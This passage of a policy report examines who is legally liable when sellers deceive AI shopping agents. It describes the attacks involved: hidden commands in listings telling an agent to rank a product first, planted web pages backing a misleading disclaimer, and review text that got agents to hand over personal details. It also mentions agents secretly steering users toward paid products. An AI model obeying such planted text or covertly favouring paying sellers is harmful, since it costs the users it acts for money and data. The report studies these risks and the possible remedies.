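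Lists of AI incidents don't fill the gap either, because they cover harm that has occurred or could plausibly occur. The OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) classes the experiments in Magentic Marketplace as background information, since no real customer lost anything. Such lists would also be unlikely to include a $7 overpayment that shoppers didn't notice, even if it happened to a million of them.

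To measure these losses, researchers would need to know which version of a listing an agent read, which other offers it considered and what the buyer received. They would then need to rerun the choice with a truthful listing to see what the agent would have bought. Sellers know what they wrote, marketplaces have the orders and returns, and agent operators have records of the offers their agents compared. Each may lack some of the records researchers need, and none has an obvious commercial reason to publish how often its customers lost money.

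## Who is legally answerable when an agent is deceived

In most consumer-law cases, a regulator has to show that a false claim was likely to mislead a person. But when an agent buys a backpack because the listing misstates what size of laptop it fits, the buyer may have seen only a price and a button, so the seller could argue that the claim misled nobody.

English fraud law already answers that argument. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by submitting a false statement to a system that responds without human involvement. In *Renault UK v FleetPro* (2007), a High Court judge saw no objection in principle to a civil fraud claim over false information given to a machine. But fraud requires dishonesty, which is hard to prove. Consumer law also covers careless statements, though its tests still refer to people.

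### Laws written for human readers

| Law | What it forbids | Who must be likely to be misled | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Deceptive practices, and unfair ones that cause substantial harm | A reasonable consumer, for deception | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| US: FTC rule on reviews | Reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product | No separate proof needed | The FTC |
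| US: Lanham Act, section 43(a) | False or misleading statements of fact in advertising, about the seller's goods or a rival's | The advertisement's audience | A business whose sales or reputation suffer |
| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading, aggressive and other unfair practices, including fake reviews | The average consumer, except for practices banned outright | National authorities, and in some countries rivals and consumer groups |
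| UK: Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Much the same as in the EU | The average consumer, with similar exceptions | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and other public enforcers |

According to the law firm Reed Smith, American law treats a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and is important enough to influence their decisions about a product. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

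A first violation of section 5 usually brings an order to stop rather than a fine. A knowing breach of the review rule can cost more than $50,000 per violation. If a court counted each fake review as a separate violation, the four that were enough to sway agents in Zendel and colleagues' test could cost more than $200,000.

The Lanham Act lets a deceptive seller's rivals recover up to three times their losses and sometimes the seller's profits. The Supreme Court said in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that misled buyers can't sue under the Act.

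EU and UK law define the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A practice is misleading if it is likely to make this person take a decision they would not otherwise take. In the EU, a seller can break the rule even with correct information if its overall presentation deceives.

### Regulators' positions on AI agents

Regulators have mostly addressed the companies that run agents, not the sellers who deceive those agents. According to the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), UK consumer law applies whether people or AI systems make the decisions. The CMA doesn't explain how to apply the average-consumer test when only software has read the claim. It opposes sweeping new regulation.

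In a proposed policy statement, the FTC (2026) says that AI companies may deceive consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the theory extends to other hidden objectives. It could therefore cover an agent that secretly favours hotels paying a commission, but probably not one that is deceived by a seller's lie, because that involves no hidden objective.

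The public could comment on the proposal until 31 July 2026. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) objected that the FTC must find an actual representation to consumers rather than assume one. If an implied claim is unclear, the FTC also needs outside evidence of how consumers understood it.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 25 September 2026 that companies are responsible for their agents under existing law and that this is not the time for new laws (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*).

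The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every EU member state. It would forbid traders from designing or running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

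The proposal also addresses AI agents that act for people (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it would protect consumers well enough in that area.

### A false specification

A false laptop size is the easiest case. The seller published it on a page that people can read, so a regulator can argue that it was likely to mislead them, even if this buyer never opened the page. The seller has a better defence if the false size appears only in a product feed, but that defence is much weaker if the agent repeats the claim to the user.

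Under the Lanham Act, courts generally presume that a literally false statement deceived its audience. A rival seller who sues still has to link the statement to its own losses. If the listing misstated a product's size, for example, the rival could rerun the agent's choice many times with the true size and measure the change in selection share. A court might not accept this in place of evidence from buyers, especially if the model has changed since the sales.

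In the EU and the UK, the claim must also affect a consumer's decision. A user who approves the cart clearly makes a decision. If the agent buys within a limit the user set weeks earlier, a court would have to decide whether the agent's choice counts as the user's.

### Hidden text addressed to the agent

A hidden command in a listing to rank a bag first makes no factual claim about the bag, so the Lanham Act's false advertising provision hardly applies. The FTC could call the concealment a deceptive practice, but the ban on unfair practices seems to apply better, because buyers can't avoid text they can't see and get no benefit from it.

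Proving substantial injury would be harder. A small loss to many people can count, but a buyer who receives an adequate bag at a fair price may have lost very little. Ferguson has also taken a narrow view of unfairness. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, and the agency cancelled the order after he became chair. But a seller who plants a command has a weaker defense than Rytr because the seller carries out the manipulation itself.

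In the EU, a regulator could rely on the general ban on practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort consumers' behaviour. Marketplace and search-engine rules against hidden text would help show what honest traders are expected to do. The proposed ban on manipulative interfaces fits a seller's own website better than a listing, because the marketplace designs and runs the page where the listing appears.

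Hacking law may not make the seller liable either. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who "intentionally access" a computer without permission, and a seller who only publishes text has arguably not accessed a computer.

### A true disclaimer backed by planted pages

The disclaimer that a shirt contains no "blizyester" is true, and Davidson and colleagues found that it broke no listing rule on the platforms they surveyed. The seller could still be liable, because the FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement creates and could treat the disclaimer and the planted pages as one campaign. Even if the disclaimer is judged separately, the pages are false. If the seller presents its own site as an independent source of product reviews, the seller may also break the FTC's review rule.

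A rival could sue under the Lanham Act if the pages count as commercial advertising and misrepresent the rival's goods. The planted texts in the experiment might qualify, because they included a warning that products without the label could contain the substance.

The main difficulty is proving who wrote the pages. A regulator or rival would need hosting records, payments or messages that connect the pages to the seller. Without such evidence, it could show only that a sentence in the listing is true and that someone unknown published a false claim elsewhere.

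Two other EU rules could apply. The directive bans outright any materially inaccurate claim about the risk to buyers' personal security if they don't buy the product, which might cover an invented health scare. For supplements, the disclaimer alone could be illegal, because EU food-labelling law bars sellers from suggesting that a food is special because it lacks an ingredient that all similar foods also lack.

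### Liability and refunds

**The seller** is the most obvious party to hold liable. In Britain, goods must match their description, and a buyer can normally reject goods that don't for a full refund within 30 days. EU law also gives buyers remedies for such goods. In the United States, a description can create a warranty if it forms part of the "basis of the bargain". Courts disagree on whether the buyer must have known about the description, which is a problem if only the agent read it.

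These rules don't help a buyer whose agent chose a bag because of a hidden command if the bag is exactly as described. Buyers in the EU and the UK can still cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. That right doesn't cover a hotel booked for specific dates. US federal law has no equivalent for ordinary online purchases, so the buyer depends on the shop's returns policy.

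**The platform** has more protection. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects a marketplace from liability for text its sellers wrote. It is less clear whether this protection covers a summary by the marketplace's own AI assistant. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for an illegal listing it doesn't know about. A marketplace can lose this protection in consumer cases if the average consumer would believe the marketplace itself supplied the information or the product. An AI assistant that restates a seller's claim in its own words may create that impression.

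Britain has the clearest rules for **the agent's developer or operator**. Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its agent's actions as it would be for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate consumers.

The CMA gives the example of a service whose agent looks for the cheapest deals that match a customer's criteria. The results should match those criteria, and the service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks offers and any links with suppliers. If the agent keeps recommending deals that don't match, the business should quickly correct its prompts or workflows. A backpack service that ignored repeated complaints about laptop sizes would therefore be at legal risk, even though the false sizes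 came from sellers.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a buyer who only overpaid for a bag could not claim under it.

**The payment provider** may refund a buyer who can't recover money from the seller. US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. It also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that never arrived or were not delivered as agreed. A fake shop's victim who paid by credit card therefore has a good case. In Britain, the card provider shares the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items costing over £100 and up to £30,000.

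A buyer who approved an overpriced bag is in a weaker position, because the charge was authorised. The signed payment records described earlier make that approval easier to prove. For debit cards and bank transfers, US rules generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the consumer gave access to the person who made it. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as such a person. In September 2026, a group of banks warned that AI shopping could outpace consumer protections, as Revell (2026) reports in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*.

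The user is normally bound by the purchase. Under the US E-SIGN Act, a contract made by an electronic agent can be valid if the agent's action is legally attributable to the user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. If no seller lied and the agent stayed within its permissions, the user may have no one to bring a claim against.

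### Whether agents should owe users loyalty

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require agents to act in their users' interests. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Biometric Update reports that the main duties in an earlier draft barred an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing reasonably foreseeable harm, or acting against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. A company could not remove these duties through its terms of service, even with the user's consent.

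The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave much like a fiduciary, a person legally bound to put another's interests first. The CMA recognises that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards more profitable products, and that buyers can seldom detect this steering. Such a duty of loyalty would apply whatever the company had promised, so it would avoid TechFreedom's objection to the FTC's theory.

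Opponents can argue that existing law is enough, which is Ferguson's position for now. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the duties could strain businesses that depend on advertising and push them towards subscriptions. Tech Policy Press notes that the bill's prerequisites are not yet in place, such as privacy and security protections for agents' dealings with platforms.

Loyalty is also hard to define when a request is vague. In PriceBench, some models booked much more expensive hotels than others, and either choice could suit a particular traveller. A developer worried about lawsuits might make its agent ask the user about everything.

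Many of the questions agents ask may be unnecessary. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open models on simulated bookings in which they had to follow the user's wishes, protect personal details and report truthfully. The more faithful models tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions. But even the best model met all the conditions in only 82% of cases, and the worst did so in 2%.

A duty of loyalty would help most against deceitful sellers when the developer is involved, for example by stopping it from taking a secret commission to favour a seller. It would not stop a loyal agent from believing a false laptop size. In Liu's test, the provider received a requested personal detail in 41% of attempts when reviews contained instructions to the agent, compared with 0.7% without them. A checklist of faithful behaviour and a filter that hid reviews and promotional labels each raised overall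 success by at most 9 percentage points on the two models tested with these extra safeguards.

The bill's separate duty of care would be more useful. It would require the skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person, so a court could examine whether the developer took reasonable precautions against false listings. Deciding which precautions are enough would be hard, since even the best of *SafeGEO*'s prompt defences often failed. The bill also requires agents to keep auditable records, which could help a buyer prove what the agent read before it chose the bag.

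But the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when a seller manipulates an agent into an unauthorised purchase. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that agents bound to act in their users' interests might ignore ordinary advertising, which would give sellers more reason to look for other ways to influence them.
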